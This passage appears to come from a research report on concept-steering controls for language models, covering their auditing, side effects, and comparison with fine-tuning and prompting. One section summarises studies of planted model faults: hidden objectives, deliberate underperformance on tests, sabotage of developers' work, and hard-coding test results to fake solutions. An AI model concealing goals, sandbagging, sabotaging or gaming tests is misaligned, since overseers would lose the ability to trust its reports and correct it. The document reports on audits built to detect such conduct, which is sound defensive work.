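Strength 4 removes the fault completely but fails the test on gambling debts, so the auditor approves strength 2. The random concepts had almost no effect, which is good evidence that the improvement came from this specific concept.

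Three faulty answers in 200 is a rate of 1.5%, but with a sample this small the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 4.3%. The uncertainty is somewhat larger still, because five answers to one question tend to resemble each other. To claim a rate below 1% with 95% confidence, the bank would need about 300 independent answers with no faults, since $0.99^{300}$ is about 0.05.

In late May the bank rewrites the system prompt, and the next weekly check finds only 83 good answers on gambling debts. The engineer sets the control's strength to zero, then reruns some saved questions with the original prompt and the original random seeds to confirm that the model gives the same answers as on 5 May. This check is possible because the control never changed the weights. But switching the control off also brings back the betting advice, so the approval on 11 May should have named a substitute,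 such as a filter that blocks answers recommending a bet, for the bank to use until it finds a better correction.

### Exercises with planted faults

In a real audit, nobody knows which faults the auditors missed. Researchers therefore plant a fault in a model and ask auditors who don't know what it is to find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes the best-known exercise of this kind, in which researchers trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it. Three of the four human teams found the objective.

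Auditing games with human players are hard to repeat. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out that people can't play the same game twice once they know the answer, and that recruiting enough experts for meaningful statistics is nearly impossible. One alternative is to have a language model do the audit, since it starts each investigation with no memory of the last.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, secret loyalty to a country and inventing citations. They trained four models for each behaviour, 56 in all. Two learned it from example conversations and two from documents describing it, and within each pair one model was trained more strongly than the other against confessing. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of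 each investigation it made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and it succeeded if any of them was right.

With ordinary chat alone, the investigator found the behaviour 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% and needed no access to the model's internals. It used a helper model to write many varied texts and collected the audited model's continuations of them.

Tools that read or changed the hidden states helped much less. They worked best on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, where they raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from conversations and had the same weaker training, the rate stayed at about 34%. On models with the stronger training, the rate was about 3.5 to 4 percentage points lower with these tools than without them.

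Sparse autoencoders added little on average but helped in some cases. One behaviour was a bias against AI regulation that appeared only in discussions of specific laws. On one model, the investigator found it in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 with an autoencoder, which brought up features for AI governance and criticism of government. But two tools that used only the model's text succeeded in 15.

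An auditor can also have the right evidence and fail to use it. One model faked solutions to programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator then asked generic coding questions and missed the behaviour. Steering the models towards honesty often made them confess to faults they didn't have, and the success rate fell to 22.3%.

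A stronger investigator might make better use of internal evidence, so these figures may understate what the tools can do. They are still a reason not to treat a list of active concepts as a diagnosis. Sheshadri and colleagues had to filter their autoencoder's output several times before their investigator could use it.

The UK AI Security Institute and its partners ran a harder exercise with human auditors. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team of three or four people tried to decide which of five models were deliberately underperforming on tests, while the people who built the models tried to fool them. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one model correctly. After another 80 person-hours, in which they were also allowed to train the models, they classified two correctly, slightly below the 2.5 expected from random guessing.

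Probes on the hidden states were more informative than transcripts, and correctly indicated deception in one underperforming model. But they raised false alarms over harmless quirks that the other side had trained into the models, and the auditors found it hard to know when to trust the probes. Training on a single correct example of the test task helped most, and restored the full performance of every underperforming model. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been deliberately underperforming. An auditor may therefore want permission to train a copy of the model, even when the correction under review involves no training.

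Anthropic tested its own pre-release audit on an easier task. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work, without teaching them to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations for each model. A human auditor used these to identify all five models correctly within two hours.

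The agent's reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Individual conversations contained clear evidence against the other two, but the agent lost it when summarising thousands of them. Auditors of a concept control should therefore receive the raw answers as well as the averages. In the bank's case, a single answer urging a customer to bet the rent money could matter more than a small change in the overall rate.

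### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Internal access can help much more if the auditor also has the model from before the fault. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models with narrow fine-tuning, which had taught them, for example, to believe false facts about baking or to give risky financial advice. The team had trained 20 of the models itself and took the others from earlier research. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 samples of unrelated text and averaged the difference between the hidden states at each of the first five tokens:

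$$\bar{\delta}_j = \text{average of } \left( h_j^{\text{fine-tuned}} - h_j^{\text{original}} \right)$$

This difference revealed the subject of the fine-tuning even on text about other subjects, so the fine-tuning had affected more than answers about baking. When the researchers translated the difference into tokens, they got words such as "culinary" for the baking model. When they added a multiple of it to the hidden states, a model trained on risky financial advice responded to a request for a joke by urging the reader to buy high-growth stocks.

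GPT-5 received these results and was asked to work out what each model had been trained to do. With the results and five questions to the models, it identified the broad purpose of 91% of them. With 50 questions and no internal evidence, it identified the purpose of 39%. It got most of the details right for 30% of the models with the internal evidence and 1% without it.

This gain is far larger than the one from internal tools in AuditBench, probably partly because Minder and colleagues compared each model with its original, whereas those tools examined only the finished model. Many of the AuditBench models had also learned to conceal their behaviour, and the two studies scored success differently.

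However, the method may not work on the faults that companies most need to find. Minder and colleagues think the traces come from overfitting, since every example in a narrow dataset has the same subject and the model learns to represent that subject all the time. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training examples weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify the purpose of the training, although in some cases the trained model had also learned the false facts less well. Broad chat training of the kind used for commercial assistants left few traces or none. GPT-4o's sycophancy came from changes to broad post-training, so this method might well have missed it.

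The finding also casts some doubt on the exercises. Sheshadri and colleagues accept that their models, which are narrow fine-tunes, may be easier to audit than models whose faults emerged gradually. Even the low success rates in AuditBench could therefore overstate how well audits would work on those models.

### Who has this access now

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model shortly before its release. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. The team's six members work at Anthropic with company equipment and internal tools. Anthropic says that evaluators need expertise and independence, which includes holding no equity in the company. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent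 chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto the team's conclusions but can require it to remove some sensitive information.

Those removals can be extensive. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. METR had the right to disclose this and to describe the kinds of evidence removed. Readers therefore know how much they have to take on trust, but they can't check the reasoning themselves. An audit of a concept control would have the same problem if the company kept its concept list or test prompts confidential.

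Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, says that access alone is not enough and that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four outside assessors, each with a limited assignment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length. Depending on the assignment, the assessors may see model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to staff.

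- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed.
- Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, has six people there for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) includes among its questions whether training rewards such behaviour.
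- Transluce has six weeks to review how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests detect problems such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire, the company behind Auto Steer, will analyse the models' internals to help monitor and debug training.

Goodfire's work is the closest to a concept audit but looks the least independent. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this resembles contract work. Goodfire could still find faults and help correct them, but a company that wanted to convince outsiders that a concept control works would need an auditor whose main duty was to report to the public.

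The publication rules are also stricter than an auditor would want. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

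The pilot may still satisfy a weaker promise made under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic, which signed the accord, says signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presents the pilot as meeting its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible.

Much of this negotiation is unnecessary for a model with public weights. Basu and colleagues tested Steerling-8B's concept controls on an Apple laptop chip, and could publish an unfavourable result without Guide Labs' approval. But an auditor can't learn from public weights which controls a particular business has switched on, so the bank in the example would still have to open its records.

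### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The people who oversee such a system must be able to detect and address "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", and to override its output or stop it. The system must also log events automatically, partly to help identify risks and substantial modifications, and the provider must keep any logs under its control for at least six months. The Act doesn't mention concept controls, but if someone suppressed a concept in a model that assesses loans, the log would need to record that change to serve its purpose.

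If a high-risk system doesn't comply with the Act, its provider must bring it into compliance, withdraw it, disable it or recall it. The Act doesn't prescribe a technique for correcting the system, so a concept control is neither ruled out nor automatically accepted. A provider that used one would have to show that the system complies when the control is on. If the control were a substantial change that the original conformity assessment hadn't foreseen, the provider might also need a new one. This assessment is the formal check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements.

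Basu and colleagues report that the US Food and Drug Administration, in its 2025 draft guidance on AI in medical devices, expects clinicians to be able to recognise when a model is wrong. They argue that regulators should require evidence that interpretability tools help people detect and correct errors, because a transparent design doesn't guarantee either. Their own Steerling-8B test would not have met that standard, because the control caused more missed detections than it corrected.

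## Does changing a concept change the behaviour as intended?

The third premise is that changing a concept corrects the fault with few side effects. Testers can score the intended change directly, but the list of possible side effects is endless. Goyal and Daumé sort these into three groups. First, steering may damage a model's fluency and unrelated abilities. Second, it may damage behaviour closely related to the target. For example, a model steered to stop refusing harmless requests should still refuse harmful ones. Third, the related behaviour may pass ordinary tests but fail on unusual inputs. Guide Labs' own steering scores for Steerling-8B cover the intended change and the quality of the writing, but not the other effects.

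### Steerling-8B's steering scores

Near the end of the main training run, Guide Labs picked 72 concepts at random and had the model continue a fixed prompt for 128 tokens. Madsen and colleagues compare three conditions: leaving the model alone, putting the concept's name and description in the prompt, and adding the concept's direction to the hidden states. A Mistral language model gave each continuation two scores from 0 to 2, one for how clearly it expressed the concept and one for the quality of the writing. A concept score of 1 means the concept is present but weak or indirect. The harmonic mean of the average concept score $c$ and the average quality score $q$, $2cq/(c+q)$, is low if either average is low.

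| Model and condition | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main run, left alone | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Main run, prompted | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Main run, steered | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Second run, steered | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

After the main run, steering brought out the concept more strongly than prompting did, but it produced worse writing and a lower combined score. Steered text scored 12% lower on quality than text the model wrote without guidance, and 39% lower than prompted text. Prompting probably improved the writing because a description gives a base model something to write about.

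These averages can hide useless answers. If one continuation scores 2 for concept and 0 for quality, and another scores the reverse, both averages are 1 and so is their harmonic mean, although neither text is useful. Madsen and colleagues therefore also calculated the harmonic mean for each continuation. For steered text after the main run, these harmonic means averaged 0.843, well below the 1.020 in the table.

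Guide Labs had published a larger test in February, in *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026), covering 100 concepts with 20 prompts each. Steering raised the concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered the quality score from 1.633 to 1.371. Nguyen concludes that both scores remained high, but if the judge used the same scale, a concept score of 0.783 is below the mark for a weak or indirect presence.

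All these scores measure how well steering adds a concept, but correcting a fault usually means removing one. Nguyen demonstrates removal on a single example, about a tenant whose landlord won't return a deposit. Removal may well be harder, because a few characteristic words are enough to bring up landlord law, while removing it means blocking the many ways of mentioning it. Guide Labs' main evidence on suppression is still its result for harmful answers, and suppression may not be the only cause of that result.

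### Training the control into the model

The concepts that failed to respond to steering after the main run, about a third of the total, were less common ones.

The design of the concept module helps explain why it mattered that training had included no such additions. The network that estimates whether a concept is present had learned to recognise the concept in ordinary text, but it had not been trained to recognise the concept's own direction when someone added it by hand.

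Guide Labs therefore prepared about 400 million tokens of text with concept labels on individual tokens, because a label on a whole chunk doesn't show which words should respond. Early in the second run, it interrupted ordinary training for four phases of 90 steps each. In these phases it added concepts' directions at the labelled positions and trained the model with two extra losses, averaged over those positions:

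$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{respond}} = -\log k_c, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{express}} = -\log \sum_{y \in T_c} p_y$$

Here $k_c$ is the module's estimated probability that concept $c$ is present, and $p_y$ is the probability of token $y$. The first loss trains the module to detect the added concept. It is 4.6 when the estimate is 0.01 and 0.1 when the estimate is 0.9. The set $T_c$ contains the tokens that are unusually common in text about the concept. The second loss is 1.6 when their combined probability is 0.2, and 0.2 when it is 0.8. Without the second loss, the module could detect the concept while the model kept writing filler.

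After the second run, both steering scores were higher, and the average for individual continuations rose from 0.843 to 0.963. The steering phases account for only part of this. In a shorter trial, Guide Labs trained the model on 10 billion more tokens without these phases, and the concept score still rose from 1.072 to 1.208, while the quality score barely changed, at 0.989. With the phases, the scores were 1.244 and 1.139. Ordinary training therefore seems to account for most of the rise in the concept score, while the steering phases mainly improved the quality of the steered text. The phases had almost no effect on five standard benchmarks.

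The final model scored 1.064 for quality, down from 1.139 in the trial. The long period of ordinary training after the steering phases may have weakened their effect, although the two runs also used different mixtures of data. The instruction-tuned version went through another round of training without the steering losses, and Madsen and colleagues give no steering scores for it.

Prompting was tested only on the model from the main run, where its combined score of 1.156 was slightly higher than steering's final score of 1.148. The extra training therefore brought steering roughly level with what prompting had achieved without it.

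Guide Labs had to train its model to make steering work. The company argues that its directions suit steering because the model already relies on them to make predictions, but its own results show that this wasn't enough. Engineers can now steer the model without retraining it only because Guide Labs did the training in advance. Adding a concept to the list after release would probably require the same preparation, including new labels.

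### Four methods on 400 clinical messages

In a triage study published in March 2026, Basu and colleagues independently tested Steerling-8B's controls and three other methods on 400 messages about patients. A doctor wrote 200 of the messages, and 132 of those were hazardous, covering 18 kinds of danger from drug interactions to suicide risk. The other 200 were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes, and only 12 of those were hazardous.

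For Steerling-8B, the researchers found the 20 concepts whose values differed most between the hazards the model caught and those it missed. They then replaced these values with a fixed number throughout the answer. They tried numbers from 0 to 1 and values typical of the hazards the model caught.

Basu and colleagues used the other methods on Qwen 2.5 7B. In the first, they trained a sparse autoencoder and held the 20 features most associated with hazards at their average level in caught cases. In the second, activation patching, they tracked how highly each layer ranked words such as "emergency", and found the largest difference between caught and missed hazards at layer 22. They then subtracted the average hidden state for missed hazards at that layer from the average for caught ones, and added the result while the model was answering. The last method uses what they call a truthfulness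 separator vector. It is nearly the same control as activation patching, but at layer 23, where a probe had been best at separating hazardous messages from harmless ones.

| Control | Model | Misses corrected | Correct detections broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to 0 | Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Hazard concepts set high, within the normal range | Steerling-8B | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 |
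| Random concepts set to 0 | Steerling-8B | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Autoencoder features | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching, strength 5 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Truthfulness vector, strength 10 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The Steerling-8B figures cover only the doctor-written messages, where random concepts did no worse than the hazard concepts. The truthfulness vector did best, but it corrected only 24% of Qwen's misses. At strength 1, the vector corrected five misses and turned five correct detections into misses, while a random direction did seven of each.

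Because the probe at layer 23 separated the messages almost perfectly, Basu and colleagues conclude that current controls don't reliably make a model's output match what it represents internally.

### How far the clinical results extend

Steerling-8B could barely do the task in the first place, flagging 35% of the hazards but also 30% of the harmless messages. According to Guide Labs' software documentation, *Steerling*, the public model was a base model. Base models haven't learned to follow written instructions, but Basu and colleagues instructed it to act as a triage assistant. A concept control can strengthen or weaken something that a model computes, but it can't be expected to supply a missing skill.

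Many of the changes in Steerling-8B's answers may have been due to chance. The researchers appear to have let the model choose its words partly at random, whereas for activation patching and the truthfulness vector they always took the most likely token. On the doctor-written messages, Steerling-8B had flagged 47 of 132 hazards, or 36%. If it had answered again with a 36% chance of flagging each hazard, it would have caught about 30 hazards it had missed and missed about 30 it had caught, which is close to the result for random concepts. A second run without changing any concepts would have shown how much of the apparent damage was noise, but the study doesn't include one.

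The control was also weak. The chosen concepts averaged 0.053 for caught hazards and 0.051 for missed ones, so setting them to zero removed very little. Guide Labs' documentation suggests values of 2.0 to amplify a concept and −1.0 to suppress it, while Basu and colleagues stayed between 0 and 1. A stronger setting might have had more effect. But the tiny difference between caught and missed hazards is also a problem for the concept approach, because it means the audit found no known concept that clearly explained the misses.

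Part of the reason may be that Basu and colleagues mistook Steerling-8B's 33,732 concepts for a medical list, although they cover subjects of every kind. It is also unclear whether their copy of the model had been through the steering phases. When Guide Labs announced the public weights in *Steerling-8B* (2026), it reported 1.35 trillion training tokens, which matches the model after the second run. But it also attributed just over 84% of the token scores to the concepts, which is closer to the 85.1% that Madsen and colleagues report before the second run than to the 87.6% they report after it.

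The result for the sparse autoencoder is weak evidence about autoencoders in general. Basu and colleagues trained theirs on only 62,662 tokens, all from the 400 test messages. On average, 1,455 of its features were active per token, compared with fewer than 300 in Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. None of Qwen's verdicts changed, even when the researchers doubled the feature values or edited random features instead. They think later layers compensated for the edit, but the result would be the same if the edit had been too weak or had never reached the model.

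The truthfulness vector may look better than it is, because the researchers calculated it from the same 144 hazards on which they tested it. They also report its corrections and losses only for hazardous messages. An intervention that made Qwen flag every message would have corrected all 79 misses without causing new ones, so we need to know how many of the 256 harmless messages the vector caused Qwen to flag. At strength 5, the vector produced a net gain of 10 cases and a random direction produced a net loss of 6, which is some evidence that the direction itself mattered. The researchers ran out of computing time before testing a random direction at strength 10.

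The gap between what Qwen represents and what it reports is probably smaller than the headline figures suggest. The probe's 98.2% measures how well it ranks messages, while Qwen's 45% detection rate depends on the cutoff for counting a response as a detection. The scoring also relied on a list of phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed advice to contact the patient's healthcare provider. Better scoring raised Qwen's rate from 45% to 73%, but Steerling-8B's only from 35% to 43%.

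The probe's task was also easier than it seems. Since 132 of the 144 hazards were in the half written by a doctor, a probe that recognised only which half a message came from would rank messages correctly about 83% of the time, counting ties as half correct. The actual probe did much better, but it already reached 96% at the first layer, which suggests that it relied heavily on wording.

The study is therefore weak evidence about Steerling-8B's controls in general. It is stronger evidence that a probe can detect a hazard without providing a reliable way to make the model report it. Even the best of these controls would be far too unreliable for clinical use.

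### Accuracy lost to steering

Researchers had known for some time that changing a concept can have side effects. In October 2024, five months after Golden Gate Claude, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* reported on turning 29 social-bias features up and down in Claude 3 Sonnet. Adjusting a neutrality feature reduced nine kinds of bias without harming the text. Other edits had side effects that were hard to predict, and extreme settings made the text incoherent.

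A bias score can also improve for the wrong reason. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* compares steering in base and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotyped answers in the base models, as intended, but in the fine-tuned models it mostly suppressed unrelated outputs. The overall scores did not show this.

Sprejer and colleagues measured how much steering reduced a model's accuracy. They gave two Llama models 171 multiple-choice questions, three from each of the 57 subjects in the MMLU knowledge test. They used Auto Steer at its default strength to push the models towards 14 behaviours, such as being humorous, formal or empathetic. GPT-4o-mini then scored the models' written reasoning from 1 to 5 for coherence and for how well it showed the behaviour.

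| Model | Method | Behaviour | Coherence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | None | 2.8 | 4.6 | 64% |
| Llama 8B | Prompt | 3.0 | 4.6 | 66% |
| Llama 8B | Auto Steer | 3.3 | 2.2 | 46% |
| Llama 8B | Both | 3.9 | 2.5 | 53% |
| Llama 70B | None | 3.1 | 4.9 | 86% |
| Llama 70B | Prompt | 3.1 | 4.9 | 87% |
| Llama 70B | Auto Steer | 3.6 | 3.9 | 73% |
| Llama 70B | Both | 3.3 | 4.4 | 79% |

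Auto Steer changed behaviour more than a prompt did, but accuracy fell by 18 percentage points in the smaller model and 12 in the larger one. The losses varied widely between behaviours. Steering the smaller model to be educational cut its accuracy to 25%, no better than guessing among four options, while steering it to be concise left accuracy at 61%. Some of the loss came from the answer format, because Sprejer and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if the model didn't mark it in the required way. But the text was mostly incoherent in those cases anyway.

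Larger changes in behaviour didn't always come with larger losses in accuracy. In the smaller model, combining Auto Steer with a prompt changed behaviour the most, yet accuracy was higher than with Auto Steer alone. This suggests that much of the accuracy loss came from the steering method rather than from the change in behaviour. Weaker steering might have reduced accuracy less, but the study tested only one strength.

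### Why side effects arise

The most common explanation for side effects is that concepts overlap. If two concepts have directions of length 1 with a cosine similarity of $\rho$, pushing the hidden state by $\alpha$ along the first direction also moves it by $\alpha\rho$ along the second. For example, if the directions for "sports betting" and "debt advice" had a similarity of 0.4, weakening the first by 5 units would also weaken the second by 2.

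Some of Steerling-8B's concept directions must overlap. The model has 33,732 known concepts, but its hidden state consists of 4,096 numbers, so at most 4,096 directions can all be at right angles to each other. Madsen and colleagues write that the concept module avoids this crowding because each concept has its own learned direction, but separate directions can still overlap.

However, crowding alone needn't do much harm. If the known directions were spread as evenly as possible, two of them would typically have a similarity of about 0.015, positive or negative. The discovered concepts are more crowded because Guide Labs saves memory by building all 101,196 of those directions from the same 256 directions, which raises the typical similarity to at least 0.06.

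Related meanings probably cause more trouble than crowding. Betting and debt come up in similar texts, so a model may represent them partly in the same way. Steerling-8B's training has no loss that separates known concepts from each other. It does have one that separates them as a group from the rest of the hidden state, but instruction tuning weakened that separation, raising the measured overlap between known and discovered concepts from 1.546 after the second run to 2.863. Madsen and colleagues are unsure why. With more overlap, suppressing a known concept is less likely to work.

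*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measures how common side effects are in three ordinary models. Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs of behaviours were linked, so steering one behaviour changed about 22 to 33 others. The median change was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. Random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007, which suggests that most side effects come from what a direction represents rather than from merely disturbing the model. Many side effects followed a single pattern in which steering tended to make answers either more elaborate or more terse, which changed both their initiative and their depth of explanation.

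Side effects also grow with strength, even after the intended effect has stopped growing. Suppose that each unit of strength adds 2 to the logit of a desired behaviour and, through overlap, 0.5 to the logit of an unwanted one. If each behaviour is a separate yes-or-no choice, and their chances start at 5% and 1%, the results are as follows:

| Strength | Desired behaviour | Unwanted behaviour |
|---|---|---|
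| 0 | 5% | 1% |
| 1 | 28% | 2% |
| 2 | 74% | 3% |
| 4 | 99% | 7% |
| 8 | 100% | 36% |

Raising the strength from 4 to 8 barely increases the desired behaviour and makes the unwanted behaviour five times as common. An engineer who measured only the desired behaviour would have no reason to stop at 4.

A strong push can also damage an answer without affecting any related concept. Language models generally rescale hidden states to a standard size as they pass through the layers. Suppose a hidden state has length 10 and an engineer adds a push of length 10 at right angles to it. Rescaling then reduces the original content to 71% of its former strength, or to 32% if the push has length 30. Later layers then have much less information about the question, the facts and the sentence so far, which may be why strongly steered text becomes incoherent.

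Increasing the strength doesn't always produce the intended effect either. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) describes earlier work by Tan and colleagues in which many behaviours couldn't be steered at any layer or strength, and some moved in the opposite direction. The third premise therefore doesn't hold for concept controls in general. It may hold for a particular concept, model and strength, but each combination needs to be tested.

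Engineers can reduce side effects by choosing a direction based on its measured effects instead of its label. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024) uses an autoencoder to measure which features a push changes, then looks for a push that changes the chosen feature and disturbs the others as little as possible. Across a range of tasks, this balanced control and coherence better than pushing along a difference between average activations or along a feature's own direction. But the method can only avoid side effects that appear in the autoencoder's features, and rare features are the most likely to be missing.

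## Concept controls compared with fine-tuning and prompting

In March 2026, Guide Labs published a direct comparison between concept control and fine-tuning. Its concept controls cut Steerling-8B's attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer, from 80% to 29%. The company says this is better than fine-tuning on 10,000 examples. If the comparison is fair, this result would be good evidence for the fourth premise, that concept controls correct a fault at least as well as retraining does for comparable effort. Prompting takes even less effort because it needs neither training nor access to the hidden states, so a concept control also has to work better than a well-written instruction.

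### The trial on harmful prompts

Guide Labs took its prompts from the WildGuard dataset, in categories such as weapons, chemical agents, self-harm and manipulation. It compared Steerling-8B without any control, Steerling-8B with concept control, and a LLaMA-8B base model it had fine-tuned on 10,000 corrective examples.

Fine-tuning was therefore applied to a different model, so the trial can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the model. There is also no result for LLaMA-8B before fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much the 10,000 examples reduced harmful answers. If LLaMA-8B's rate of harmful answers had fallen from 90% to 35%, for example, fine-tuning would have reduced it by 55 percentage points, compared with 51 for concept control, even though Steerling-8B ended with the lower rate.

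The steered model was a base model, which had never learned to refuse anything. The trial suggests that concept control can do part of what post-training normally does. It doesn't show whether concept control can correct the faults that remain after post-training, which developers of released models have to deal with.

Guide Labs doesn't say how many prompts it used or who or what judged the answers. With 100 prompts, a measured rate of 29% would be compatible with a true rate of about 21% to 39%. With 1,000 prompts, the range would be about 26% to 32%. A fall from 80% to 29% is too large to be due to chance in either case, but a narrow lead over the fine-tuned model could be due to chance.

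The effort each method takes is also hard to compare. Concept control needed no corrective examples, which is an advantage if experts have to write them. But Guide Labs had already used about 400 million labelled tokens to make Steerling-8B respond to steering. Fine-tuning may also need far fewer than 10,000 examples. OpenAI needed only 140 to correct its malicious copy of GPT-4o, although it had planted that fault itself.

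### Deciding when to refuse

One of Guide Labs' two controls copies the concept values of a refusal onto a harmful prompt. In the company's example, the model lists household materials for an explosive device before the change and answers with the refusal afterward.

An operator can't leave this control on all the time, because the model would then refuse requests for recipes too. The operator therefore needs a way to detect harmful prompts, but a program that can detect them could print the refusal itself, without touching any concepts. A filter that caught 64% of the harmful prompts would have matched the trial's result, since 36% of 80% is 29%. Guide Labs didn't need to detect harmful prompts in the trial because every prompt came from a harmful category, so a program that refused everything would have scored a perfect 0%.

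Suppression is easier to leave on. An operator could permanently weaken a concept for explosives and accept somewhat worse answers about mining and fireworks. However, Guide Labs describes suppressing the concepts that were active during a harmful answer. It doesn't explain whether it used one list of concepts for every prompt or made a new list after seeing each harmful answer. Only a single shared list would work on new prompts.

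The most serious gap in the trial is that Guide Labs reports no refusal rate on harmless prompts for either model. A question about which cleaning products are dangerous to store together involves much the same concepts as a request for help making a toxic gas. If the controls made the model refuse both, the attack success rate would fall, but the model would be worse for most of its users. Fine-tuning can cause the same problem, so a fair test would measure it for both methods on the same model.

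### From AxBench to SteerScope

Independent researchers have compared steering with fine-tuning and prompting more carefully, though on ordinary models and not on Steerling-8B. The best-known early comparison is *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of 500 concepts. Each method has to work a concept, such as baseball, into the answers to unrelated instructions. A language model scores every answer from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expresses the concept ($C$), how relevant it is to the instruction ($I$) and how fluent it is ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

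$$O = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the scores for concept, relevance and fluency, so it is zero if any of the three is zero. An answer that scores 2 for the concept, 1 for relevance and 2 for fluency gets 1.5. In the original results, prompting did best and features from sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines.

Some later methods have changed these rankings. *Steering LLMs?* labelled autoencoder features by matching them to the tags that people give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and chose a separate strength for each feature. On several of the sites, the features scored about as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small correction to some of the weights. They still scored below prompting. The procedure kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, so it shows that good features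 exist, but an engineer trying to correct a particular fault may find that none of them fits it. The paper calls feature steering "controlled damage" and describes it as less useful in production than in research.

A method called A-PSR has beaten prompting on the benchmark's own score. It learns a direction for each concept and a gate that sets the steering strength separately at every token, so it can steer strongly where the concept fits and very little elsewhere.

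AxBench measures few side effects, however. SteerScope, which Yang and colleagues released in October 2026, measures many more. It uses 15 metrics to compare 23 methods on the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 models. The methods include LoRA, full fine-tuning and two kinds of prompting. In the better kind, a language model writes a short instruction for each concept.

Eleven of the metrics cover side effects: relevance, fluency, general knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, following precise instructions, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, harmful answers and refusals of harmless requests. Yang and colleagues average the losses:

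$$\text{side effects} = \frac{1}{11} \sum_{j=1}^{11} \frac{x_j^{\text{before}} - x_j^{\text{after}}}{s_j}$$

Here $x_j$ is the score on metric $j$, reversed where lower is better, and $s_j$ is the length of its scale. A result of 0.10 means the model's scores fell by a tenth of the scale on average.

Every steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also caused more side effects. At its best setting, A-PSR raised the concept score by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one, with side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. An engineer who needs a very strong effect might accept those side effects. Engineers can also adjust the strength of steering, whereas the tested prompts had only one setting.

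The result doesn't depend much on weighting the eleven metrics equally. Yang and colleagues tried a million random weightings, and in more than 99.8% of them, no rival had both a stronger effect and fewer side effects than prompting. When they drew weights concentrated on a few metrics, the figure fell to 89% on the smaller model and 92% on the larger. They also chose each steering method's strength using the same questions they scored it on, which probably gave steering a slight advantage.

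Still, an average over eleven metrics can hide a serious fault. A control that raised the model's refusal rate on harmless requests by 55 percentage points, and changed nothing else, would score only 0.05. Methods that ranked well on the other side effects often did not rank well on these refusals, so Guide Labs would have to measure them directly rather than infer them from good results on fluency or general knowledge.

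SteerScope's main limit for this question is that, like Guide Labs' own steering scores, it measures adding a concept but not weakening one. The models it tests are also small and date from 2024. None has built-in concepts, although steering in Steerling-8B, which does, scored only about level with prompting in Guide Labs' figures.

### How the methods carry over to other languages

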